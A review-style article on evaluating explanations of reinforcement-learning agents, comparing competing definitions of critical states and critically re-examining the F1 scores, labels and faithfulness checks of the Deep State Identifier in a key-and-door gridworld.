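# Testing Explanations of Reinforcement-Learning Agents Against Human-Annotated Critical States

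## What a critical state is, and why there is rarely a correct answer to check against

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, called the reward. Over many attempts it changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers have trained agents this way to play Atari games, Go and StarCraft II and to control robots, and they now use the same approach to train language models that search the web. Most such agents run on neural networks, and nobody can tell from a network's weights why the agent took one action rather than another. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to explain these choices. Some of its methods go through a long run of the agent and pick out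 the few moments that decided how the run ended. Their picks are hard to check because, for most environments, nobody has a list of the right moments to compare them with.

The Atari game Pong illustrates the basic terms. Two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and whoever misses it loses the point. The agent controls one paddle. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, which takes the current picture and gives an action, or a probability for each possible action. An episode is one run from start to end, here a game that lasts until one side has 21 points. The return is the total reward of the episode, usually discounted so that a reward k steps in the future counts only γ^k as much as a reward now. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a point 459 steps ahead counts about 1% as much as a point now. The Q-value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action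 a in state s and follows its policy from then on.

Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, compare two moments of this game. When the ball is far away, it may not matter whether the paddle goes up or down, because there is plenty of time to correct a wrong move. When the ball is very close, a wrong move can lose the point. The Q-values of "up", "down" and "stay" are nearly equal while the ball is far away and spread apart as it approaches. Roughly, a critical state is one like the second moment, where the agent's action matters much more than usual for the outcome, but most of the difficulty lies in making this definition exact.

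An analyst who wants to know why an agent lost may have to search an episode of thousands or even millions of steps, and a team supervising several drones or self-driving trucks cannot watch all of them all the time. A detector, meaning any method that gives each step of an episode an importance score, would direct their attention to the most important steps. This score is often called a confidence score, which is unfortunate because it is not a calibrated probability unless someone has shown it to be one.

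### Features of a frame and steps of an episode

Most explanations of reinforcement-learning agents address something other than critical states. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) separates feature-level methods, which look for the parts of an observation that influenced the agent, from state-level methods, which look for the steps of an episode that most affected its performance. A typical feature-level explanation is a saliency map, such as a Pong frame with a heat map over the pixels that mattered for the choice of "up". A state-level explanation of a lost game of Pong is a row of frames with a coloured bar underneath, red at the moments that were important to the defeat and yellow elsewhere.

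A saliency map may correctly show that the agent attended to the ball even in a frame that was not critical, because every action would have led to the same result. This report covers state-level explanations, which have been studied less than feature-level ones. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers and found 13 that explain a particular sequence of behaviour, the category that includes the search for important steps, and 54 that explain a single action by the importance of features.

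### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and the two qualities are easy to confuse. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its output. They were writing about language processing, but the distinction also applies to detectors of critical states. A detector is plausible to the extent that it flags the states people expect, and faithful to the extent that it flags the states that in fact drive the agent's behaviour or its return. Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, make a similar distinction between an explanation's fidelity to the system and its "persuasibility", or usefulness to its human users.

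*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical self-driving car whose policy treats three situations as ones where it must stop: a red light, a pedestrian on a crosswalk, and an empty crosswalk. The last is a mistake, and a passenger who learned of it might well decline the ride. A person labelling the critical states of this car's journeys would leave the empty crosswalk unmarked, since nothing there requires a stop. A faithful explanation of the policy has to flag it, and so would lose marks against the human labels at the point where the explanation is most informative.

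Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should use neither human judgements of an explanation's quality nor human "gold labels". They argue that people who already understood the model would not need the explanation, and that labels reflect the labeller's view of what the model ought to do. This conclusion may be a little too strong for agents. If the task is simple and the agent plays it well, the steps that matter in the task could largely coincide with the steps that matter for this agent. Labels of the former would then be decent evidence about the latter, but only once someone has established that the two coincide.

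Faithfulness does not provide a single standard either. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three standard measures can rank the same two explanations of an individual model output in opposite orders. One measure, sufficiency, tests whether the output is preserved when only the parts the explanation selects are kept. Another, comprehensiveness, tests whether the output degrades when those parts are deleted. The same conflict can arise in an agent's episode. Suppose that two frames each reveal on their own that the agent has won. A detector that flags only one of them scores perfectly on sufficiency, because a predictor can tell the result from that frame, but fails on comprehensiveness, because the predictor can still tell the result from the other frame.

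### The competing definitions

Huang and colleagues start from the policy. A state is critical if the policy strongly prefers a few actions there, which they measure by entropy:

H(π(·|s)) < t

Entropy is zero when the policy always takes the same action and largest when all actions are equally likely. The user sets the threshold t. An ordinary policy may be nearly deterministic everywhere, which would make every state critical under this definition. Huang and colleagues therefore train their agents with an algorithm that rewards randomness, so that the agent acts at random where the choice hardly affects the return and purposefully where it does. Even then, they found the policy a less reliable guide than Q-values, because an agent can get this reward by exploiting quirks of the environment.

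Their alternative measures what is lost by acting at random instead of choosing the best action:

max Q(s, a) − mean Q(s, a) > t

An older measure compares the best action with the worst. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, wanted a trained agent to advise a learner a limited number of times, and to save the advice for states where it counted. Their importance score, which they credit to earlier work by Clouse, is

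I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that condenses an agent's behaviour into a short summary, uses the same formula to select scenes. *From Actions to Words* (2025) uses HIGHLIGHTS as a baseline. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) keeps the algorithm but replaces the formula with the gap between the best action and the second best.

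Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, derive their measure instead of postulating it. Before the agent acts, its future return is uncertain. Once it has chosen an action, some of that uncertainty is gone. Karino and colleagues define the importance of a state as the average reduction:

SI(s) = Var[return] − E[Var(return | a)] = Var[Q(s, a)]

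The second equality is the standard decomposition of a variance, so the score can be computed from the Q-values without the whole distribution of returns. All actions get equal weight. In a 121-cell maze with a wall of cliffs down the middle and one gap in the wall, the score was highest in the gap, where a step up or down is fatal. In Breakout, the flagged frames were those where the player had to move toward the falling ball. One later frame scored low because the paddle was already certain to hit the ball, so a nearby ball is not enough to produce a high score.

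Karino and colleagues call the top ten per cent of states critical. This means they don't need a threshold in units of reward, which would mean something different in every game. It also fixes the share of critical states in advance, regardless of how dangerous the environment is.

Two invented states, each with four actions, show how far these formulas can disagree. In state A the Q-values are (1, 0, 0, 0), so one action succeeds and three fail. In state B they are (1, 1, 1, 0), so three succeed and one fails. The entropy row is for a policy that always takes a best action and breaks ties at random.

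| Measure | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst Q-value | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of Q-values | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Best minus average Q-value | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Best minus second-best Q-value | 1 | 0 |
| Policy entropy (low means critical) | 0 | 1.10 |

A and B are equally critical by the best-worst gap and by the variance. A is three times as critical as B by best minus average, and B is not critical at all by the gap to the second-best action. The formulas disagree even though the Q-values are known perfectly, because they give different weight to whether a disaster is available and how easily the agent could reach it by mistake.

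Grushin and colleagues give a stronger argument against variance. Suppose a state has 21 actions, and the policy's choice yields 100 while every other action yields −100. Any departure from the policy loses 200, and the variance is about 1,814. In a second state, the 21 actions yield −100, −90 and so on up to 100. A random action there loses only 100 on average, yet the variance is about 3,667. If criticality is supposed to track how much an agent loses by making mistakes, variance ranks these two states in the wrong order.

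*Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (Liu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) defines critical states by the information they carry about an episode's return, using only video and making no reference to actions. One network learns to predict the return of an episode from its frames, and a second learns a mask that gives each frame a value between 0 and 1. Training pushes the mask to keep as few frames as possible while the first network can still predict the return from what remains. The frames it keeps are the critical states. This definition can disagree with every formula above. For example, when the ball in Pong has already passed the paddle, no action can change the outcome and all the Q-values are equal, but the frame is strong evidence that the agent is about to lose a point.

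Human judgement is the remaining candidate. In *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning*, Spielberg and Azaria (2019) have a human trainer assign each state a criticality between 0 and 1, which the learning algorithm uses to decide how far ahead to look. For a tennis game much like Pong, they gave a 1 to every state in which the ball was moving toward the agent, though they acknowledged that other choices were possible. Huang and colleagues count a Pong state as uncritical as long as the paddle has plenty of time to reach the ball. The two groups would therefore mark different parts of an episode as critical, even though the games are simple and nearly identical.

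Human intuition and the formula can also disagree about a state that both can assess. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the best-worst gap to a small version of Pac-Man and finds that the important states are right next to the food. These states fit the formula because eating the food and turning away from it have very different values. But they are useless as guidance, because it is already obvious that Pac-Man should eat food one square away.

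### Critical for whom?

Recent work on language-model agents has added definitions that reverse some of the earlier ones. In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study agents that answer questions by repeated web searches. They resample the agent's action at a given state many times, let the agent continue without further randomness, and measure the standard deviation of the final reward. Across 294 states from 70 tasks, more than half had almost no influence on the outcome, and about a tenth had a standard deviation above 0.4. This is good evidence, at least for agents of this kind, for the premise behind research on critical states, that few moments decide an episode.

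Shen and colleagues then found that critical states had higher entropy than the rest, with a medium-to-large difference (Cliff's delta 0.42, which means that a critical state had the higher entropy in roughly 71 per cent of pairings with an uncritical one). Huang and colleagues treat low entropy as the mark of a critical state. Both can be right, because Huang's agents learned to act randomly where nothing was at stake, whereas a language model spreads its probability when several continuations look reasonable. The results also differ because Shen and colleagues' definition varies only the actions that the policy itself would take, so a policy that always picks the same action in a given state has a criticality of zero everywhere. The policy assumed in the table scores zero in both A and B because it never picks a failing action. A policy that chose uniformly at random would score about 0.43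 in both.

*Critical-State RL* (2026) studies multi-turn tool use and defines a critical state as a class of situations, such as discovering that a needed function is missing. A class counts as critical only relative to a given policy and a reference policy. The definition also requires, among other things, that a label for what happened there become available within a few turns, long before the episode ends. It is meant to find states that can be used for training.

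Whether a state counts as critical depends on which actions one considers. Spielberg and Azaria give the example of a car driving along a straight road with no traffic. The state seems uncritical, but if the driver suddenly turned the wheel hard, the car would hit a wall, so by that standard the state is critical. Huang and colleagues use almost the same scene to illustrate a state that is not critical: on a highway with no vehicles nearby, they write, it does not matter whether the car speeds up or slows down slightly, or turns slightly to either side. Their conclusion depends on considering only slight changes in speed and direction.

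State B is a simple version of this road, with three harmless actions and one crash. The best-worst gap gives it the maximum score because a crash is possible. Best minus average gives it a quarter of that, and would give it even less if there were more harmless actions. Spielberg and Azaria suggest giving more weight to plausible actions, perhaps based on the agent's current behaviour. That seems sensible for a competent driver, but it makes criticality depend on the agent's habits as well as on the road, so a state can stop being critical because the agent has become reliable in it. Counting the crash even when the agent is unlikely to choose it is useful for finding where a malfunction would be dangerous, but probably not for finding which of the agent's actual choices decided the game.

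### Why ground truth is scarce

Ground truth here means an independent record of which states are critical, used to score a detector. Such records are rare partly because researchers disagree about the definition, and a detector that correctly follows one definition loses points when scored against a record made under another. The records would still be rare if everyone agreed on a definition.

Part of the difficulty is that rewards, as Liu and colleagues point out, may be sparse and delayed, so it is often unclear which decision points produced a given return. In Pong, the agent loses a point only after the ball has gone past, and the error may have happened many frames earlier. If an environment gives a reward only at the end, that single number covers the whole episode and doesn't show how much each decision contributed.

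Whether a state is critical also depends on the agent's policy. A Q-value is the expected return if the agent follows its own policy after the action, so an agent that will miss the next ball anyway has less to gain from saving this one. Further training changes the Q-values, so labels can go out of date. Defining criticality by the optimal policy would make it a property of the environment alone, but Grushin and colleagues reject this as impractical because finding an optimal policy can itself be an intractable problem. The agent's own Q-values don't provide a correct answer either, because in most environments they are a network's estimates, and the action an agent rates worst may not be bad. Even accurate Q-values can be a misleading guide to turning points. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023), states chosen for large Q-value gaps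 proved unsuitable for the user studies, because after a single deviating action the agents went straight back to their original path and the two futures looked almost identical.

Long episodes are slow to label by hand. In the data that Liu and colleagues collected, a successful episode in a small gridworld takes about 32 steps and an episode of the Atari game Seaquest about 2,650. Their test set has 200 gridworld episodes and 2,000 Seaquest episodes, or about 6,400 frames and 5.3 million frames. At one second a frame, a person could label the gridworld episodes in under two hours but would need nearly 1,500 hours for Seaquest. One second is optimistic, since a critical state may be part of a pattern that unfolds over many frames. Liu and colleagues call manual labelling in a general environment "expensive and impractical", and they designed their detector to learn without it.

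Even a patient labeller's labels reflect only one person's judgement. Huang and colleagues refer to the set of states that a human expert considers critical, but concede that they do not know this set and that it may differ between users. Yang and colleagues note more generally that different users want different explanations. For example, an engineer may prefer a detailed account of a self-driving car's decision, and the driver a short one.

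Researchers have therefore turned to several kinds of check, some of which use human labels where they are affordable and some of which do without:

- People mark the critical steps of an episode by hand, and researchers score the detector by its agreement with the marks.
- Researchers plot the detector's score over an episode, or display the highest-scoring frames, and judge whether the peaks fall in sensible places.
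- They replace the agent's actions at the flagged steps with random ones, or disturb its observations there, and measure the loss of reward.
- They obtain a reference answer from simulation, as Grushin and colleagues do when they estimate the expected loss from a run of random actions, or from a task built so that its critical steps are known in advance.
- They show the flagged states to people and test whether it helps them, for instance to decide when to take control from the agent, as Huang and colleagues did.
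- They use the flagged states to improve the agent and see whether its return goes up.

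## Scoring a detector against human labels in a gridworld

Human labels are easiest to trust in a task so simple that anyone can see which steps matter. Liu and colleagues chose such a task to test the Deep State Identifier, the video-based detector they presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2023. An agent walks through a small grid of rooms, fetches a key and opens a locked door. The researchers marked the steps around these events as critical and compared the detector's scores with these labels. The complete method reached an F1 score of 80.28%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged steps that carry a label) and recall (the share of labelled steps that the detector flags). A high F1 score is easier to reach when more of the steps carry a label, and in this test a detector that flagged every step may already have scored 69%.

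### How the detector learns without labels

The Deep State Identifier combines a network, G, that predicts an episode's return with a detector, D, that masks the episode's frames. In the gridworld, the return is treated only as success or failure, so G learns to classify recorded episodes as one or the other. D gives each frame a mask value, m, which is the frame's confidence score. Multiplying each frame by its mask value produces a masked episode. A value of 1 leaves the frame unchanged, 0.5 halves its brightness, and 0 blanks it out.

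The detector learns by minimizing three losses, or penalties, together, without labels for individual frames. In the formulas below, s is the frames of an episode, y is its actual return, and "error" is how far G's prediction is from y. Each loss is summed over all training episodes.

The importance preservation loss is the error G makes on the masked episode:

L_imp = error(G(s × m), y)

It grows when the mask removes frames that G needs, which stops the detector from discarding them. On its own, it has the trivial solution of keeping every frame.

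The compactness loss is the sum of the mask values:

L_com = Σ m

This penalizes keeping every frame, but the detector may now drop critical frames to make the mask smaller.

The reverse loss inverts the mask, so that G receives what the detector discarded:

L_rev = −error(G(s × (1 − m)), y)

Because of the minus sign, the loss falls as G's predictions from the discarded frames get worse, which penalizes a detector for discarding useful frames. The pseudo-code in the supplement differs slightly from this formula in that it pushes G's output on the discarded frames toward 0.5, which is complete uncertainty. That version fits the stated purpose better, because if G is reliably wrong about a result with only two possible values, the discarded frames still contain enough information to determine the result.

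The total loss weights the three parts by 1, 0.005 and 2. Training alternates between the two networks, with G learning from complete episodes and D from masked ones. After training, D runs alone. For the gridworld labels, Liu and colleagues used a version of D that reads the episode both forwards and backwards. Each step's score therefore depends on later frames, so this version can explain finished episodes but can't provide warnings while an episode is running.

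### The rooms, the key and the labels

The task, KeyCorridorS6R3, belongs to MiniGrid, a collection of small grid environments. According to the Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor* page, the agent has to pick up an object behind a locked door, and must explore to find the key in another room. The instructions give no clue to where the key is. In the layout Liu and colleagues show, six rooms open off a corridor, the object is a ball, and the agent starts at a random place in the corridor. It sees only a seven-by-seven patch of squares. To succeed, it opens unlocked doors, picks up the key, unlocks the yellow door and reaches the ball.

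The successful episodes come from an optimal policy based on depth-first search, and additional data comes from a policy that explores at random. The training set has 1,000 successes and 1,000 failures, and the test set has 200 of each.

The supplement says that the critical states are those immediately before or after the agent opens a door or picks up a key, and that one can find them by visual inspection. The main paper is less consistent. It describes the labelled states in its example episode as those immediately before such actions, but elsewhere also counts states immediately after the agent opens a door. Including the states afterwards roughly doubles the number marked as critical.

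The choice of agent helps the test, because what matters in the task probably also determines the agent's decisions here. An optimal search procedure goes to the key because the task requires it, and it does not act on errors such as a mistaken belief about empty crosswalks.

The labels may not match a given definition of criticality. In the cliff maze that Karino and colleagues used, a wrong step in the gap was fatal, but in KeyCorridor the agent can undo almost any mistake. The reward for success is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed), so turning away from a door and back reduces the reward by two steps' worth, the same as in the middle of the corridor. A detector that computed the difference between the best and worst Q-values perfectly would therefore give labelled and ordinary steps similar scores, and would agree poorly with the labels.

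The labels mark subgoals, which are events the agent cannot succeed without. Other researchers also use key-and-door tasks to study subgoals. For example, *Assessing the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs for Action Evaluation in RL* (2024) takes recorded demonstrations from a related environment, KeyRoom, and asks language models to judge whether a transition achieves a subgoal.

The Deep State Identifier defines critical frames as those that reveal the return. Subgoals are closer to this definition but still match it only loosely. An agent that has just opened the locked door must already have found the key, so a detector could flag only that moment, give G nearly all the evidence of success it needs, and miss most of the labels.

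### What an F1 score of 80 means

Liu and colleagues trained the detector with different combinations of the three losses and scored each against the labels:

| Losses used | F1 score (%) |
|---|---|
| Importance preservation only | 68.98 |
| Importance preservation and compactness | unstable |
| Compactness and reverse | 74.42 |
| Importance preservation and reverse | 76.09 |
| All three | 80.28 |

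The full method does best. The paper reports a relative gain of 16.38% over the first row, which is a difference of 11.3 percentage points. All five rows are versions of the same method, so the comparison includes no rival detector or trivial rule.

The paper also describes how the incomplete versions fail. With only the importance preservation loss, the detector gives high confidence to all states, so it marks them all as critical. Without the reverse loss, it marks none as critical. If it marks none, precision is zero divided by zero, which may be why the table has a word in that row instead of a number.

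The claim about the top row makes it possible to estimate something the paper leaves out, the share of steps that carry a label. The calculations in the rest of this subsection are the present author's own. Call the share p. A detector that flags every step finds all the labelled ones, so its recall is 1, and its precision is p. Its F1 score is then

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

If this equals 0.6898, then p = 0.6898 / (2 − 0.6898) = 0.526. About 53% of the steps would be "critical", or 17 of the 32 steps in an average successful episode.

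That would be a strange result, because the method is based on the premise that a few decision points often determine the return, and only about a tenth of the states that Shen and colleagues studied were highly critical.

It is also hard to reconcile with the labelling rule. The successful episode pictured in the paper contains five labelled events: three openings of ordinary doors, one key and one locked door. Labelling one step before and one step after each event would give at most ten labelled steps, or 31% of an average successful episode, and including the ball would raise this to 38%. If p is 35%, flagging every state scores about 52, which is 17 points below the 68.98 in the top row. In that case, the version trained on importance preservation alone had learned something about the labels, and the paper's claim that it flags every state is wrong.

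So the published F1 score, the description of the top row and the labelling rule as written are inconsistent. The labels may cover three or four steps around each event instead of two, or the top-row detector may have given high scores everywhere but still fallen below the cut-off on many steps. Averaging F1 over episodes instead of pooling the steps would not explain the inconsistency, because the curve 2p/(1 + p) bends downward, and the average share of labelled steps would then have to be at least 53%. Random flagging by the top-row detector would not explain it either. Flagging a random fraction q of the steps gives an expected F1 of roughly 2pq/(p + q), which is lower than the score for flagging all of them, so p would have to be even higher.

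Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that a classifier with no information about the labels maximises its expected F1 by calling everything positive, whatever the share of positives, p. Guessing scores about 50% on a balanced yes-or-no test, but the F1 score it achieves depends on p, so F1 needs a trivial baseline beside it.

The table gives the baseline for three values of p. It also gives kappa (agreement corrected for chance) between the labels and a detector with an F1 of 80.28, assuming the detector's precision and recall are equal.

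| Share of steps with a label | F1 from flagging everything (%) | Kappa at an F1 of 80.28% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 0.78 |
| 35% | 52 | 0.70 |
| 53% | 69 | 0.58 |

The same F1 score would therefore be impressive at 10% but less so at 53%, where the detector still beats the trivial rule, but the rule alone would achieve a good part of that score. *The Dutch Draw* (Van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2022) uses an F1 of 0.8 as its example of a score that is "basically meaningless" without a frame of reference. It proposes a baseline, which is the best score achievable by flagging a random sample of any size, and shows that for most measures this means flagging everything or almost nothing.

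Another weakness of F1 is that it ignores true negatives, which here are the ordinary steps that the detector correctly leaves unflagged. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) raises this problem for evaluating language models used as judges, and recommends averaging the share of positives and the share of negatives that are classified correctly. A detector that flags every step always scores 50% on that measure. Liu and colleagues could equally well have kept F1 and published p.

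### Details missing from the paper and its supplement

Liu and colleagues say they "intuitively labeled" the states. Neither the paper nor the supplement reports who labelled them, how many people took part, whether two people ever labelled the same episode, or how far they agreed. Neither gives the number of labelled episodes or steps. The test set has 400 episodes, but the paper does not state whether all of them are labelled, or what the labels in a failed episode look like. An agent wandering at random may open a door that leads nowhere useful, and under the rule as written that would count as critical too.

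The missing agreement figures are perhaps the least serious of these omissions. If the labellers followed the rule in the supplement exactly, two of them would hardly ever disagree, and a short program with access to the agent's actions could replace them. Agreement matters more when labelling requires judgement, and here it is uncertain exactly what rule the labellers followed and how much judgement they used.

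A bigger problem is that the paper doesn't report the cut-off, the score above which a step counts as flagged. The detector produces scores between 0 and 1, but F1 requires a yes or no for each step. Ordinary states had average scores a little above 0.5, so the obvious cut-off of 0.5 might have flagged a large share of them. The paper also doesn't say whether all five versions in the ablation used the same cut-off. Choosing one separately for each version, using the labels, would inflate all their F1 scores by different amounts.

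The F1 scores also have no error bars, although other experiments in the paper do. It is therefore hard to tell whether the 4-point difference between the bottom two rows of the ablation is more than random variation between training runs.

### Labels and the choice of settings

The Deep State Identifier trains without ground-truth annotations, since none of its three losses uses a label. The abstract describes the method as working without them, but the labels may have been used to choose the loss weights.

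Liu and colleagues write that they searched a range of values and then used the best settings found on the gridworld in every other environment. The supplement reports F1 on the gridworld for thirteen settings, varying one weight at a time:

| Weight varied | F1 from lowest to highest value tried (%) |
|---|---|
| Importance preservation (0.5 to 1.5) | 76.68, 77.50, **80.28**, 78.18, 78.83 |
| Compactness (0.001 to 0.01) | 76.69, 78.44, **80.28**, 78.26, 76.44 |
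| Reverse (1.5 to 2.5) | 77.77, 77.04, **80.28**, 78.76, 83.78 |

The published setting, in bold, has the highest value in the first two rows. The paper does not say which measure was used to choose the "best" setting, but F1 against the human labels is the only one reported for each setting. If F1 was the criterion, then human labels helped to select a detector presented as needing none.

One score in the table is evidence against this suspicion. Raising the weight of the reverse loss to 2.5 gave 83.78, clearly the highest score, but the researchers kept the weight at 2. If they had been tuning hard on the labels, they would presumably have chosen 2.5, though they may have run this part of the table after fixing the setting.

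The effect on the headline result looks modest, since the published setting scores about two points above the 78.2 average of the twelve neighbouring settings. Two points matter for the ablation, though, because some of those neighbours score only 76.4 to 76.7, barely above the 76.09 of the version with no compactness loss. The paper reports no comparable search for that version. (The supplement lists the spread in each row as a "variance" of 1.22 to 2.39, but these figures are standard deviations.)

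The leak should be smaller in the other environments. Pong and Seaquest had no labels to tune on, and three weights cannot carry much information from the gridworld labels. The F1 score is the result most at risk from the leak, because the supplement mentions no separate set of labelled episodes for choosing the settings.

A similar problem arose on a larger scale in computer vision. In weakly supervised object localisation, a network learns to locate an object in a picture from labels that only name the object. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, found that researchers were using full location labels to choose settings and cut-offs for methods that were supposed to work without them. Published scores on one benchmark of bird pictures had risen from 49.4% to 62.3%. When Choe and colleagues gave every method the same number of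 location labels for tuning and the best cut-off for its scores, the five newer methods showed no major improvement over the original baseline. On ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures, a simple model trained directly on those few location labels did better than all of them.

The remedies Choe and colleagues use would be easy to apply here. They tune on one set of labelled examples and compute the final score on another. Where the labels allow it, they measure precision and recall across all cut-offs, so they don't have to pick one. They also ask how well a model could do if it were trained on the tuning labels. In the gridworld, a small classifier trained on a handful of labelled episodes might well beat 80%, because the rule it has to learn is little more than "the agent is next to a door or a key". That result would show how much of the F1 score reflects an easy task. The Deep State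 Identifier could still be useful, since it is meant to work where there are no labels.

### Predicting the result from kept and discarded frames

The supplement also contains a check that needs no human labels. Liu and colleagues gave the return predictor G three versions of each episode: the complete episode, only the frames the detector kept, and only the frames it discarded. They then measured how often G predicted the result correctly. If the detector is good, G should have high accuracy on the kept frames (sufficiency) and do no better than chance on the discarded ones (comprehensiveness). Both criteria also appear in *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers.

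| Version of the detector | Complete (%) | Kept (%) | Discarded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, importance preservation only | 90.07 | 90.07 | 44.57 |
| Convolutional, without reverse loss | 91.45 | 87.71 | 89.28 |
| Convolutional, without compactness loss | 91.45 | 91.39 | 76.12 |
| Convolutional, all three losses | 90.78 | 89.45 | 64.55 |
| LSTM, all three losses | 98.66 | 98.44 | 55.58 |

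The bottom row is for the LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the episode in both directions. The frames it keeps serve almost as well as the complete episode, and the frames it discards are nearly useless. The discarded frames may be even less useful than 55.58% suggests. The test set has equal numbers of successes and failures, but successes are longer, averaging 31.97 steps against 25.72. If the accuracy counts steps and not episodes, always answering "success" scores 55.4% and always answering "failure" scores 44.6%. The supplement doesn't state the unit, but the top row fits this reading almost exactly. That row's detector keeps everything, so its discarded frames are practically blank and G can only give a constant answer.

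The check adds information about the version without the reverse loss, which had only the entry "unstable" in the F1 scores. In that version's row, the discarded frames predict the result slightly better than the kept ones, so the mask has not separated useful frames from useless ones. The total weight of the mask fell to 8.79, from 63.74 for the detector that keeps everything. The detector probably dimmed all frames together. The convolutional network rescales its internal signals, so uniformly darker frames should change its output very little, and dimming everything satisfies the compactness loss without selecting anything. The reverse loss blocks this solution, because inverting such a mask would pass nearly complete frames to G.

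The weights also qualify the supplement's claim that the method identifies few states. The full method's total weight was 57.35 with the convolutional network and 41.05 with the LSTM. If 63.74 is the total for keeping every state in both cases, the detectors kept about 90% and 64% of the available weight, which is a lot for a method that looks for a few decisive moments.

The check is partly circular as evidence of faithfulness. The importance preservation loss trains the detector to keep G accurate on the kept frames, and the reverse loss trains it to make G fail on the discarded ones. Good results on new episodes show that this training worked and generalized, but they are weaker evidence that a different predictor, or a person, would find the discarded frames uninformative.

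Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, show that such a check can mislead badly when the selecting network and the predicting network learn together. In their example, a selector reveals a single pixel of a handwritten digit, and the predictor still names the digit with 96% accuracy. The selector has recognised the digit itself and encodes the answer in the pixel's position. *Hide&Seek* (2026) finds that such leaks can also arise where the answer depends only on which side of a threshold an input falls. An episode with two possible results would need an even simpler code, such as keeping an early frame for success and a late one for failure.

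The Deep State Identifier is probably safe from the plain form of this problem. Its pseudo-code updates G only on complete episodes, so G cannot learn a code from the masks, although the paper's formula for joint training, read literally, would allow it. But when a predictor is trained only on complete inputs, its behaviour on masked ones is hard to interpret. G might fail on the discarded frames because they contain no evidence, or because dimmed frames are unlike anything in its training data. Jethani and colleagues also describe this drawback, and propose training a separate evaluator on randomly masked inputs and using it to judge the selections. This would take very little compute in an environment this small.

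It is also unclear what G learned to recognise. The successes come from an optimal policy and the failures apparently come from random exploration, so G could tell them apart by whether the agent moves purposefully or wanders, without using any information about keys. Length may also help, since the failures are shorter, even though an agent in KeyCorridor fails only by running out of time. Choe and colleagues prove a related result for images: if water is a better sign of a duck than the duck's feet are, no threshold on a perfect classifier's scores will separate the duck from the background. Frames of aimless wandering may play the same role as the water, predicting the outcome better than some critical states do. Failures from an agent that searches competently but never finds the key would make a harder and more informative training set.

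The human labels could compensate for this weakness, since a detector that flagged only wandering would match them poorly. But the two checks can disagree even when a detector is good. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) points out that the passages people mark as the reasons for a classification do not necessarily score well on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, although researchers treat them as a gold standard. The gridworld labels could be tested the same way, by measuring how well a predictor does with only the human-marked frames and then with only the unmarked ones. If the predictor could still infer the result from the unmarked frames, a detector faithful to its own definition would have to disagree with the labels, and the labels would account for part of the gap between 80% and 100%. Liu and colleagues report no such comparison.

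## Reading confidence plots and highlighted frames

A confidence plot shows where in an episode a detector goes wrong, which an F1 score doesn't. It takes a few minutes to make. The researcher runs the detector over a recorded episode and plots its score at each step against time. Liu and colleagues plot an episode of the key-and-door gridworld this way and shade the steps they had marked as critical. A good detector's line rises in the shaded blocks and falls between them. A peak outside the blocks may be a false alarm, and a flat stretch inside one may be a miss. If a peak comes a step late, the detector has found the right event but would still lose points on F1.

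Liu and colleagues report that their line is high at the marked steps and low elsewhere. They also draw a line for each combination of training losses, which makes it easy to see how the incomplete versions fail. With only the importance preservation loss, the line is high and almost flat. The supplement gives the variance of that version's scores as two millionths, so a typical score differs from the average by about 0.001.

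### Average scores by type of state

One episode may not be representative, so Liu and colleagues also average the scores over steps of the same type, using four random seeds. The scores below are percentages of the maximum. The rows for doors and keys cover the steps just before and after the action.

| Type of state | Mean score | Standard deviation, as printed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, whole episode | 53.66 | 0.12 |
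| Ordinary, before picking up the key | 49.59 | 0.13 |
| Ordinary, after picking up the key | 56.58 | 0.10 |
| Trying the locked door without the key | 50.81 | 0.08 |
| Opening a door without the key | 67.13 | 0.12 |
| Picking up the key | 78.35 | 0.04 |
| Opening a door with the key | 80.65 | 0.06 |
| Opening the locked door | 87.55 | 0.01 |

The ordering is sensible. Opening doors and picking up the key score higher than ordinary steps, and opening the locked door scores highest. The most convincing row is perhaps the one for trying the locked door without the key. This has no effect and scores barely above ordinary steps before the agent picks up the key, so the detector does not simply respond to the sight of a locked door.

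Liu and colleagues emphasise that opening a door scores 13.5 points higher when the agent holds the key, and they conclude that the detector captures the dependency between getting the key and opening the door. But ordinary steps also score 7 points higher once the agent has the key, so about half of the rise is not specific to doors.

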